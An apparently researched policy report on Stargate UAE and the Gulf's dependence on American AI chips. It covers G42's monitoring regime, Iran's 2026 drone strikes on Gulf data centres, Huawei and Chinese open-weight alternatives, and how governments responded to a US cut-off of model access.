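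These benefits are financial, and they depend on the companies' profits and on American goodwill. MGX's paper gain on Anthropic would pay for about half a gigawatt of data centre capacity, based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE. But MGX would still need an export licence to fill that data centre in Abu Dhabi with Nvidia's chips.

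## Who controls an American-equipped data centre in Abu Dhabi?

An AI chip in Abu Dhabi sits in an Emirati building, runs on Emirati electricity and is subject to Emirati police powers. The UAE could seize the machines or switch them off within hours, but it could not replace or update them. An AI data centre soon loses its value without new chips, software updates and customers, most of which come through American companies. Since March 2026 the owners have also had to plan for attacks by Iran, which has shown that it can shut down a data centre from across the Gulf.

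### Who owns and uses the campus?

The five-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus is being built on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, near an air base that hosts American troops. Its first part, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster, will cost $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, is constructing the buildings, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle are to operate the cluster. The partners have not named the landowner in their announcements, but Emirati law applies whoever owns the land.

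The UAE has nearly met its first construction target. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) promised 200 megawatts in 2026, while the Emirati embassy's website promised 500 megawatts for the same year. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that Khazna announced on 8 December 2026 that it had finished the two buildings meant to hold the 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site was only then entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and controls. There was no public sign that the buildings were doing customers' work.

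Ownership of the chips is harder to establish. The plan reported in 2025 gave American companies four-fifths of the UAE's chips, but the partners have not published the split for these two buildings. The recipient also matters, because BIS's list of approved recipients includes G42 and Core42 but not Khazna. Khazna can presumably house the servers, but a supplier might need a licence to deliver them to Khazna as their owner.

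Emiratis will buy most of the computing as a service. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the full gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, also wants to sell AI services abroad, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. An order like that of June 2026 binds the American developer wherever its servers are, so an Emirati ministry could still lose access to an OpenAI model hosted in Abu Dhabi.

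### What American officials can see

G42 keeps its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of security rules and barriers around the machines. Al Otaiba said in 2025 that the RTE would involve regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. G42 says it includes controls on entry and log-in, staff screening, continuous logging and the separation of regulated equipment from everything else.

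In October 2025 Semafor described how some of this worked in practice. The computing equipment was physically separate from the security cameras and the cooling system, so an intruder who hacked a camera could not reach the servers through it. G42 also measured how much computing each customer used, and a sudden rise might reveal that someone was training a model large enough to worry a government. In March 2026 American officials acknowledged that the RTE was already working, and both governments called it a "gold-standard framework", according to The National.

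In February 2026 G42 announced that it intended to go further by building a "common operating picture" of American AI chips. This is a military term for a single display that gives every commander the same current information. G42's version would show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The company also plans to track use down to the token, the fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state, told Congress the day after the announcement that the system was a voluntary pilot that other large companies might copy (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*).

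G42 has not published a design, but engineers already know how to do parts of this. To check a chip's location, a trusted computer nearby can send it a puzzle that only that chip can answer and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. To protect usage records, each machine can sign its entries with a secret key, so that later changes are easy to detect.

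It is unclear how much of the system exists. In April 2026 the US State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The UAE Embassy's web page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as a pilot that gives American partners real-time visibility. Neither source specifies how many chips are covered, which American agency would watch the display or what that agency would do about a suspicious customer.

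Even in a complete system, a signed record could prove that a certain account used a certain chip for six hours, but it could not rule out that the Singaporean company behind the account is working for a Chinese one. Checking that takes ordinary investigative work. The public descriptions also don't mention a switch that would let Americans turn the chips off. If officials in Washington disliked what they saw, their options would be to ask G42 to stop or to withhold future chips, and if G42 no longer wanted American chips, it could close the display.

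The arrangement reverses one of G42's original aims. Semafor traces G42's secure systems to a 2018 American law that can oblige companies such as Microsoft to hand over customers' data in criminal cases, even when they store it abroad. The UAE saw that law as a threat to its control over its data, and G42 built data centres partly in response. G42 now proposes to show American officials who is using those data centres, even when there is no criminal case.

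### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon explained why foreign companies in poor countries often lost control of mines and oil fields. A company can choose among countries before it invests, and nobody knows whether the site will pay, so the host government offers generous terms. Once the company has spent its money and found the ore, it cannot take the mine elsewhere. The risk that justified the generous terms has gone, and local staff have learned the business. The government then asks for higher taxes, a share of the company or all of it. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain".

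The Gulf states have won such bargains before. In 1950 Saudi Arabia obtained half the profits of Aramco, which was then American-owned. It bought a quarter of the company in 1973, raised its share to 60% in 1974 and owned all of it by 1980. Abu Dhabi took 60% of its main oil concessions in the same years but left the foreign companies 40%, which gave them a reason to keep their engineers there.

Could Abu Dhabi do the same to an American company's AI chips? Suppose it seized 100,000 of them, about enough for the first 200 megawatts. At the rent assumed earlier, $3 an hour for each chip, they would earn $2.6 billion a year at full use. If newer chips elsewhere halved the value of their work every two years, their total revenue from then on would be:

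$2.6 billion × 2 ÷ ln 2 ≈ $7.6 billion

That is less than three years' revenue at the starting rate, before paying for electricity and repairs. An oil field with the same starting revenue and steady output for 30 years would bring in $79 billion. Seizing the same chips four years later would yield only $1.9 billion. A chip owner can therefore improve its position by letting the installed machines age, unlike a mine owner, whose position weakens as the mine proves productive.

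The seizure would also end the supply of new machines, and probably of Nvidia's software updates and spare parts. American-operated chips might be worth most to the host just after a large delivery, but seizing them would forfeit all later deliveries. This agrees with research on other industries. In 1987 the political scientist Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on American manufacturers in developing countries and found that host governments did not steadily gain power over them as they had over mining companies. A factory that kept needing new technology from its parent company was less useful to a government that took it over.

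| Part of the site | Who holds it | What the UAE could do without American consent |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and electricity | G42's Khazna and Emirati utilities | Keep them, raise the price or cut the power |
| Installed chips | G42 and American companies, in unpublished shares | Seize them and run them as they age |
| New chips and updates | Nvidia and other suppliers | Nothing |
| OpenAI's models | OpenAI | Disconnect them, or try to copy them |
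| Usage records | G42, with American access planned | Close them to the Americans |

The UAE could make milder demands, such as a higher electricity price, more jobs for Emiratis or a reserved share of the computing capacity. Vernon's reasoning applies better here, particularly to companies that pay for their own buildings. Microsoft, for example, cannot move the buildings or power connections of its Emirati data centres to another country.

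At Stargate UAE, however, G42 is making the fixed investment. Soliman (2026) writes in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Gulf states often provide the project capital to persuade American cloud companies to come. This leaves G42 with a half-finished campus designed for American chips and tenants, while the tenants can place their next order in another country. In Vernon's terms, Abu Dhabi is in the mining company's position. Its best protection is the shortage of sites with enough electricity, which makes it hard for OpenAI to leave quickly. If more sites become available elsewhere, G42 will have less bargaining power.

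### Too much American computing under a foreign government?

Some Americans worry about how the same campus will affect the United States. Just Security criticised the July 2026 rule for giving up control over compute and expects the rule to increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy. It also warns that the weights of models running in the Gulf may become harder to protect from theft.

The usual reply is that the American side would otherwise have less computing power. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that the United States must add capacity in partner countries to outscale China. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, a Stargate UAE partner, has said he does not know how the United States could win without partners that have capital and energy.

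Which side is right depends largely on whether chips or electricity are in shorter supply. A data centre in Abu Dhabi adds to total computing capacity if American companies have more chips than they can power at home. But chips still seem to be short, which weakens the reply, because in a shortage every chip sent to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for data centres in Virginia. The Gulf's advantage in speed was also small. Just Security puts the average time to connect a 100-megawatt data centre at about 22 months in the UAE before the war, compared with two years in the United States.

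For now, there is little risk that Abu Dhabi could use the campus as leverage over the United States. The first 200 megawatts equal 1.3% of the compute that the United States had at the start of 2026, and American companies could replace that much without much trouble. The full five gigawatts would equal a third of it, though the American total will have grown long before the campus is full. The United States also has leverage over G42, which in March 2026 had four times as much computing capacity there as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026).

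Theft is the more immediate worry, since a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. Researchers from the think tank CSIS visited a G42 data centre and, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, found no evidence against the claim that its security matched ordinary American commercial standards. They doubted whether such standards would stop a foreign intelligence service in either the UAE or the United States. In Abu Dhabi, though, the people with access to the building work for a company whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser.

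### The attacks of March 2026

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. Another strike landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. This was the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

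AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). In one building, water rose to more than an inch and the strikes disabled over a dozen server racks, according to CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*. Banking apps, card payments, taxi and delivery services and business software failed across the region. The disruption to banks, payments and ride-hailing lasted more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026).

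Cloud companies normally prepare for the loss of one building. AWS divides each region into several zones, so a customer with copies in two zones can survive a fire in one of them. This works poorly against an enemy who can hit two sites in one morning and strike again later. By 24 March a second zone in Bahrain was having problems while the first was still out of service, according to Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a status page kept by an AWS customer. Just Security reported in July that Iranian missiles had hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again after a ceasefire collapsed. In September, AWS still listed its services in the region as disrupted.

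AWS told customers to move their work to regions outside the Middle East, but data localisation laws prevented some from doing so. Gulf states had passed these laws, which require organisations to store certain data inside the country. The UAE's 2019 health data law, for instance, generally keeps patients' records there. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* contends that Gulf governments could not legally follow AWS's advice, so their most sensitive data stayed in the facilities under attack.

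That commentary names no law or agency, so it is hard to judge how many services were stuck. Semafor cites the research firm DC Byte as finding that customers had rerouted their major workloads, so the problem was probably confined to governments, banks, hospitals and similar bodies, though these are the ones whose failure hurts a country most.

Keeping all data in one country protects it from foreign courts and companies, but it also puts every copy within range of the same missiles. Ukraine changed its law a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 so that government data could move to clouds abroad. Estonia keeps copies of important state records in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" that remains under Estonian control. The UAE could keep copies abroad too, perhaps in the French campus that MGX is helping to build, though its data would then depend on France as well.

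### Why Iran chose Amazon

Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that, according to Iran's Fars news agency, the attack in Bahrain aimed to identify the data centre's role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The American military uses AWS, and several news organisations reported that it ran Anthropic's Claude on AWS for intelligence work during the war. But nobody has shown that the damaged buildings held military work. RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether they did, and suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors, disrupt daily life and use up its enemies' air defences.

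Iran seems to have considered American ownership when choosing among possible targets. Chinese cloud companies also operate in the Gulf, and Responsible Statecraft reports that Iran did not attack their data centres. It adds that G42 was one of only two non-American companies on the Revolutionary Guards' published list of technology targets, and attributes this to G42's decision to side with American suppliers. That explanation goes a little far, since Iran also attacked ports, hotels and other sites with no connection to AI, and the UAE supported the American side in the war. But the partnership did give Iran another reason to attack, although Abu Dhabi had hoped it would bring American protection.

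On 3 April a Revolutionary Guards general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, published a video showing satellite images of Stargate UAE. According to Small Wars Journal, Iran would attack the campus if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power stations and desalination plants. Abu Dhabi could have lost a $30 billion project because of a decision made in Washington. Iran is not known to have hit the campus.

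### Investors stayed, on more expensive terms

Amazon's share price rose after the attacks. Some analysts expected cloud companies to earn more as customers paid to store data in more places. Semafor pointed out that the attacks had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres. The British developer Pure DC paused decisions on expanding in Abu Dhabi, while Brookfield said its $20 billion venture in Qatar would continue. By September Humain was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centres in the kingdom, according to Al-Eqtisadiah.

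Soliman expects the Gulf's plans to survive, but he admits that the large American cloud companies have said little and that some are waiting to see how the war ends. He argues that state funds can be patient because they invest for generations. But state funding also makes the investors' calm less reassuring, because a foreign partner can afford to stay when a Gulf state puts up most of the capital and will bear most of the loss.

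The war has also changed the economics of building data centres in the Gulf. Just Security modelled a UAE data centre with a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost each year. For Stargate UAE's full gigawatt, the insurance alone would cost about $150 million a year. On these fairly mild assumptions, returns fell below those of a similar data centre in the United States. Commercial investors may therefore want a subsidy to build in the Gulf, unless American sites run short of power.

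### Defending a data centre

A data centre is large, easy to find and full of exposed equipment. An attacker can stop the chips from running by destroying the cooling units outside. Soliman says such a site could either have its own air defences or rely on the national system that also covers cities and military bases.

National systems did well in the war's first months. By 6 May, Soliman reports, Iran had launched 5,208 drones, of which 253 hit something, so the defenders kept out about 95%. He concludes that defending AI data centres is feasible. But a 95% success rate is less comforting for one important target. If Iran sent 20 drones at the campus and each had a 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one hit would be:

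1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Dedicated defences that stopped 99% would reduce it to 18%. They would also cost money every year, whether or not Iran attacked.

The UAE may disperse its five-gigawatt data-centre campus to give Iran smaller targets. According to The Straits Times, six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that Emirati officials were revising the design. The first phase would stay where it was, with extra protection, but the rest would probably become a network of sites around the country. Officials were considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also included interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

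If the campus were split into ten equal sites, destroying one would remove a tenth of the capacity. Dispersal makes it harder to train one very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It matters much less for answering customers' questions, which each site can do independently. Dispersal would also complicate American oversight, because anyone with satellite images can watch a single campus in the desert, but not machines inside a mountain in Fujairah. As the UAE hides more machines from Iran, American officials will have to rely more on inspections and on G42's own records.

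The UAE also depends on the United States for some of its air defence. Its Patriot and THAAD interceptors are American, and Washington must approve sales of more. The UAE has some choice of air defence supplier, having ordered a South Korean medium-range system in 2022, whereas no Korean company sells an equivalent to Nvidia's chips. But a long war would exhaust interceptor stocks quickly, while the United States would need interceptors for its own forces. The UAE might then have to ask Washington for missiles to protect the data centre, in addition to chips.

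## What could the Gulf states use if American supply stopped?

If American supply stopped, the Gulf states could keep many everyday AI services running on chips already in the region, using Chinese open-weight models and a few of their own. But they could not stay near the frontier of AI for long, because no supplier outside the United States can sell them comparable chips in the quantities they want.

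### Chips from someone other than Nvidia

Kachwala reports in *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus* that G42 has considered AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as extra chip suppliers for the Abu Dhabi campus. AMD is the closest substitute for Nvidia because its chips can train large models. Cerebras makes processors the size of a dinner plate, on which models answer questions very quickly. Qualcomm's data-centre chips are for running trained models, and Humain agreed in October 2025 to install 200 megawatts of them.

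These suppliers need the same export licences as Nvidia for their powerful chips. G42 provided 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024, but BIS could still have blocked Cerebras's shipments to G42.

South Korean chips would probably be subject to American export controls too. Saudi Aramco's venture fund Wa'ed has invested in Rebellions, a South Korean company that designs chips for running AI models. But the foreign direct product rule, which covers chips made abroad with American technology, would almost certainly apply to a chip powerful enough to replace Nvidia's.

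### What Huawei can sell

That leaves Huawei, the only large supplier that would sell without seeking American approval. Customers outside China have been able to rent clusters of its Ascend 950 chips since 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says it designed the service to sustain a training run for 40 days and to recover from a failure within ten minutes. Those are sensible targets, since large clusters break down often, but no overseas customer can have completed a 40-day run yet.

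Each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best. Huawei's published specification gives the Ascend 950 about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half as many as an H100 and a fifth as many as a GB300-class processor. Huawei makes up for this by linking thousands of chips into one machine, which uses more electricity. Abu Dhabi can afford the electricity more easily than most places, but it would struggle to get enough chips. To match a one-gigawatt site with 500,000 GB300-class processors, it would need:

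500,000 × 4,950 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 2.5 million Ascend 950s

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei hoped to make up to 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside its Ascend chips) in 2026. Even if Huawei met that goal, a single Gulf site would need more than a year's output.

Chinese customers also want those chips. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That is the company's own claim, but it suggests that most of the output stays in China. Capacity seems tight even for phone chips, which are far smaller. In *Huawei doubles down on smartphones as EV sales slow* (2026), the Huawei executive Richard Yu says he hopes that China's chip factories will one day make enough for the company to sell devices with its own chips abroad.

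### The American penalty for buying Chinese

A Gulf company could lose its American supply by buying Huawei's chips as insurance. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) explains a rule against buying, financing, storing, using or servicing an item that one knows is connected with a breach of the EAR. BIS reasons that Chinese companies probably used American software or factory equipment to make their advanced AI chips, without the required licence. On that view, anyone in any country who uses such a chip without BIS's permission is at risk.

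The guidance names three older Ascend chips, but only as examples. The Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, well above the 4,800 at which BIS's strictest controls on data-centre chips begin, so the same presumption should apply to it. Penalties include prison, fines and loss of export privileges. Losing export privileges would mean no more American chips for G42.

The warning seems to work. Within a week of it, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using 3,000 Ascend chips, then withdrew the announcement the next day.

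If Washington had already cut a Gulf state off, its threat against using Huawei's chips would lose much of its force, though it could still impose financial sanctions. Turning to Huawei is therefore least risky for a Gulf state after it has lost its American supply, but by then it would have had little chance to practise with Huawei's chips. Renting time on them over the internet might let it practise earlier, because BIS did not say whether renting counts as "using" them. That question matters more now that Huawei sells such a service abroad.

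### Models from the Gulf

Models are easier to replace than chips because they are files, which a country can copy. Institutions in all three Gulf states have built their own models, usually with foreign hardware or a foreign base model (a general model that another developer trains further).

| Model | Builder | What it took from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, 2023 | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s, rented from Amazon |
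| Jais, 2023 | G42 and an Abu Dhabi university, MBZUAI | Cerebras machines in California |
| K2 Think, 2025 | MBZUAI with G42 | Alibaba's Qwen as the base model, Cerebras chips to run it |
| ALLaM, 2024–25 | Saudi data authority, later Humain | Meta's Llama 2 as the base for early versions |
| Fanar, 2025 | Qatar Computing Research Institute | Google's Gemma 2 as the base for one version |

Work on these models continued while the chip licences were delayed. AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* notes that Humain launched its Arabic chat app in August 2025 and the UAE released K2 Think in September, before either country's national company had approval to buy Blackwell chips.

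K2 Think combined a Chinese base model, Alibaba's Qwen, with American chips. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* found no evident contractual barrier to this, even though G42 had removed its Chinese hardware. In January 2026 MBZUAI released a second version on a base model of its own. That gave the UAE more control over future versions, but the first was already fairly safe, because it would have kept working if Alibaba had withdrawn Qwen. The UAE would have lost only access to later versions of Qwen.

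The Gulf's models are small. The first K2 Think has 32 billion parameters and the version of ALLaM behind Humain's app has 34 billion, while the largest Chinese models have more than 2 trillion. Small models can still be useful for Arabic services. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Trump's AI thaw* describes Falcon Arabic, which the Technology Innovation Institute trained on several Arabic dialects, and Qatar supports Fanar partly because models trained on foreign data carry foreign assumptions about family and society. But none of the Gulf's models could replace a model like Mythos 5 for a security team that lost access to it.

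After a cut-off, the Gulf could train a large model on chips it already has approval to buy, if those chips had arrived and it had enough skilled people and good data. G42's November 2025 allowance was 35,000 chips. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, all 35,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 17 days. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about a fifth as many operations. The Gulf's model would still be well behind the frontier of late 2026.

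### Chinese models that anyone can download

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025. This gap does not matter much to a ministry that wants to summarise documents, though it matters a great deal to a company competing with OpenAI.

Developers keep releasing new AI models that can be downloaded. For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai had made GLM-5.3 available for download by late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

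The Gulf has enough hardware to run such models. A 2-trillion-parameter model needs 2,000 gigabytes when stored at one byte per parameter. A server with eight GB300-class processors has about 2,300 gigabytes of fast memory, so it can hold one copy and have a little memory left for processing requests. G42's 35,000 chips could hold more than 4,000 copies, each serving many users at once.

A downloaded model also protects secrets better than a hosted service. As *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* explains, a national oil company that uses AI to plan its trading reveals its production forecasts in the questions it asks. American courts may be able to obtain those questions from an American operator, and a Chinese hosted service would expose them to a different foreign company. A country that runs the model on its own machines can keep the questions private. It still becomes somewhat dependent on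 the model, because replacing one that public services have adapted to their own data is expensive.

The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) suggests that a strategy built on American chips may struggle against cheap, capable Chinese models. The article is right about the models, but even a free model needs chips to run on, and the chips in the Gulf's newest data centres are usually American.

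### China has started to control exports too

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would let China restrict exports of large models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, have more than 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten most capable (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the size limit (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). The ministries would ban exports outright only in narrower cases, such as models trained on highly sensitive national data.

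Beijing does not seem to want to stop exports altogether. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal exempts technology already in the public domain and promises simpler licensing for open-source releases. Stan quotes an account affiliated with the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, have registered and obtained permission for open-source release and overseas licensing. Public comments on the proposal closed on 15 November. Companies already have to register some transfers.

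The exemptions are less useful, though, to a country that fears being cut off. The draft leaves access over the internet uncontrolled, which a supplier can end immediately, but controls the transfer of the most capable models, which a customer could keep permanently. A Chinese model good enough to replace the best American ones would almost certainly meet the top-ten test, so its transfer would be controlled. Internet access may also be restricted. AsiaOne reports that in July Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreigners' access to the country's most advanced models.

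The draft's chip controls cover know-how more than finished goods. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions design technology for AI chips built from several pieces of silicon placed or stacked together, and Stan also mentions high-speed links for large clusters. These controls would mainly affect a Gulf state that wanted to license a Chinese design and have its own chips made. But the ministries promise simpler licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad, which implies that Huawei could need Beijing's permission to open a large one in Riyadh.

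### Europe and the neighbours

The UAE has also invested in European AI. MGX owns shares in Mistral and is its partner in the French campus. PubAffairs Bruxelles also describes Colosseum, a supercomputing project in Italy that G42 is pursuing with the Italian company iGenius. Colosseum uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips but operates under European law.

These sites would help if BIS stopped licensing shipments to the UAE, because a data centre in France could still buy chips without a licence and Emirati customers could use it over the internet. Paris is about 5,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, which would add at least 50 milliseconds to each answer, but that hardly matters for most uses. Emirati law would still keep patients' records in the UAE. The sites would not help if BIS put G42 or MGX on its list of restricted companies, because the restriction would apply to those companies in France and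 Italy too.

Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models, which gives Gulf governments an open alternative to Chinese models. But no European company can replace Nvidia's chips.

A Gulf state could in theory also rent computing from a neighbour that still had American supply, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia are building rival systems and have not pooled their capacity or purchasing. Both countries cut trade and transport links with Qatar from 2017 to 2021, so Qatar in particular has reason not to rely on them.

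### A stopped supply, year by year

Suppose a country holds 2% of the world's AI compute on the day its supply stops, and buys no more. If the world total grows *g*-fold each year, the country's share after *t* years is:

share = 2% ÷ *g*^*t*

At 2.5-fold annual growth, the share falls from 2% to about 0.13% after three years (2% ÷ 15.6). The fall is steeper under a more recent estimate from Epoch AI, which in January 2026 put growth in the world's AI computing capacity at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

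| Years without new chips | Share at 2.5-fold growth | Share at 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.80% | 0.61% |
| 2 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.06% |

All the country's machines still run in this example. A hospital that uses them to read scans gets the same service as on the first day, or perhaps a better one, because new open-weight models often do more with the same hardware. But a company selling AI services abroad struggles, because after three years its rivals have many times more computing power and much lower costs.

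The Gulf could fare worse than this, because the 2% counts every chip in the UAE, whoever owns it. Under the plan reported in 2025, American companies would own four-fifths of those chips. If they had to switch them off, the country's share would fall from 2% to 0.4% on the first day. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a halt in new chips alone would take about 21 months to reduce the share that much.

Hosted models would probably become unavailable first, within hours, as they did in June 2026. Technical support could follow within days if Washington ordered American companies to stop providing it. When BIS restricted American help to advanced Chinese chip factories in October 2022, the toolmakers KLA and Lam Research began withdrawing staff from the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory within a week. G42 would then have to learn to run Stargate UAE without Oracle and OpenAI.

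Software problems would develop more slowly. Installed programs would keep working, but without updates from Nvidia the operators could not fix newly discovered security flaws, and new open-weight models might eventually require software the operators could not get.

Losing the supply of spare parts would have a fairly small effect. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded 220 interruptions in 54 days from faulty processors or their memory, equivalent to about 9% of the processors a year. If every fault destroyed a processor and the country had no spares, it would lose about a quarter of its machines in three years, and its share at 2.5-fold growth would be 0.10% instead of 0.13%. In practice, technicians can fix some faults and take parts from broken servers. A shortage of pumps or power equipment could stop a whole hall, but companies outside the United States also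 make these.

A government that expected a cut-off could prepare fairly cheaply by stockpiling spares, downloading the best open models and having its own engineers run part of the site. But only another source of chips would slow the decline shown in the table.

### Did leaving Huawei cost the Gulf its alternative?

Responsible Statecraft argues that by cutting out Chinese providers, the Gulf states gave up the only form of technological diversification that could have protected them. The opposing view is that Huawei never had anything good enough to matter.

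The first claim is an exaggeration, because the Gulf gave up only some of its Chinese technology. G42 removed its Huawei equipment, but Huawei's role in the 5G network of the Saudi telecoms company STC remains intact. According to Zalayat, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent still supply data and cloud infrastructure in all three countries, partly because Chinese equipment is tens of per cent cheaper. The United States granted the Blackwell approvals of 2025 on condition that the UAE and Saudi Arabia keep the new systems physically separate from anything using Huawei technology. Qatar is not publicly known to have made a similar commitment. The Gulf did not give up Chinese models at all, as K2 Think shows.

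The record up to 2025 suggests that China could not have replaced the United States as the Gulf's supplier of AI chips. That year, Huawei offered the UAE a tiny fraction of the number of chips G42 hoped to buy from Nvidia. If G42 had kept its Chinese suppliers, it would probably have had a small, slow cluster and none of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Even a poor substitute can help the Gulf states bargain. PubAffairs Bruxelles attributes the Trump administration's easing of chip controls partly to fear of losing ground to Beijing. If that is right, the Gulf states were already getting better terms because Huawei might one day become a serious competitor. Threatening to switch works best for a buyer that could do it, and G42 is less able to switch than it was in 2022.

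G42 has mainly lost practice with Huawei's chips. Engineers usually program Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's software, CUDA, and Huawei's need a different set of tools. Moving a large service from one to the other can take months, even for people who know both. A small cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips, kept running since 2023, would have given Abu Dhabi a team that knew how to make the move. It would have cost little compared with Stargate UAE, but since BIS's warning in May 2025 it would have put G42's entire American supply at risk. By then, American rules were a bigger obstacle to preparing than G42's own decision.

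By breaking with Huawei, the Gulf has therefore lost very little computing power so far, but it is somewhat less ready for a cut-off. It will lose more if Huawei can make enough Ascend 950s to export them in bulk. Saudi Arabia might then switch more easily than the UAE's national champion, since STC already works with Huawei, though on mobile networks rather than AI clusters.

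## What can countries with less money learn from the Gulf case?

Few governments can copy Abu Dhabi. Portugal and Chile have no sovereign fund that could promise Washington $1.4 trillion, and they pay far more for electricity than Saudi Arabia does. But many countries have advantages that the Gulf states lack. Portugal has a defence treaty with the United States and belongs to a European Union market of about 450 million people. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each supply a part of the chip industry that American companies cannot quickly replace.

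Alliances seem to have helped countries such as Poland get chips without a licence, but they gave no protection when the United States cut off access to two models in June 2026. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* reported that even Washington's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) lost access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reportedly lost access too.

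### What governments said and did after the model order

French politicians reacted within days. The former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, and the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a dependent nation could be "unplugged overnight", as Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Citing the Anthropic case, France also announced that it would replace software from the American data company Palantir with a French product, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The switch reduces France's dependence on one American supplier but does not give France another frontier model.

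Kerry (2026) reports in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. The Commission had announced its main plans earlier, on 3 June, when it proposed two laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, and set a target of €422 billion of investment over ten years. Nolan notes that the Commission had not settled where the money would come from.

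Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Canada released a new AI strategy in the same week as the order, promising Canadians a choice of AI tools through alliances with like-minded countries. Canada's C$2 billion plan for domestic computing dates from 2024. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that national security now depended on the country's AI capability. The British government had already set aside up to £500 million in 2025 for a Sovereign AI Unit.

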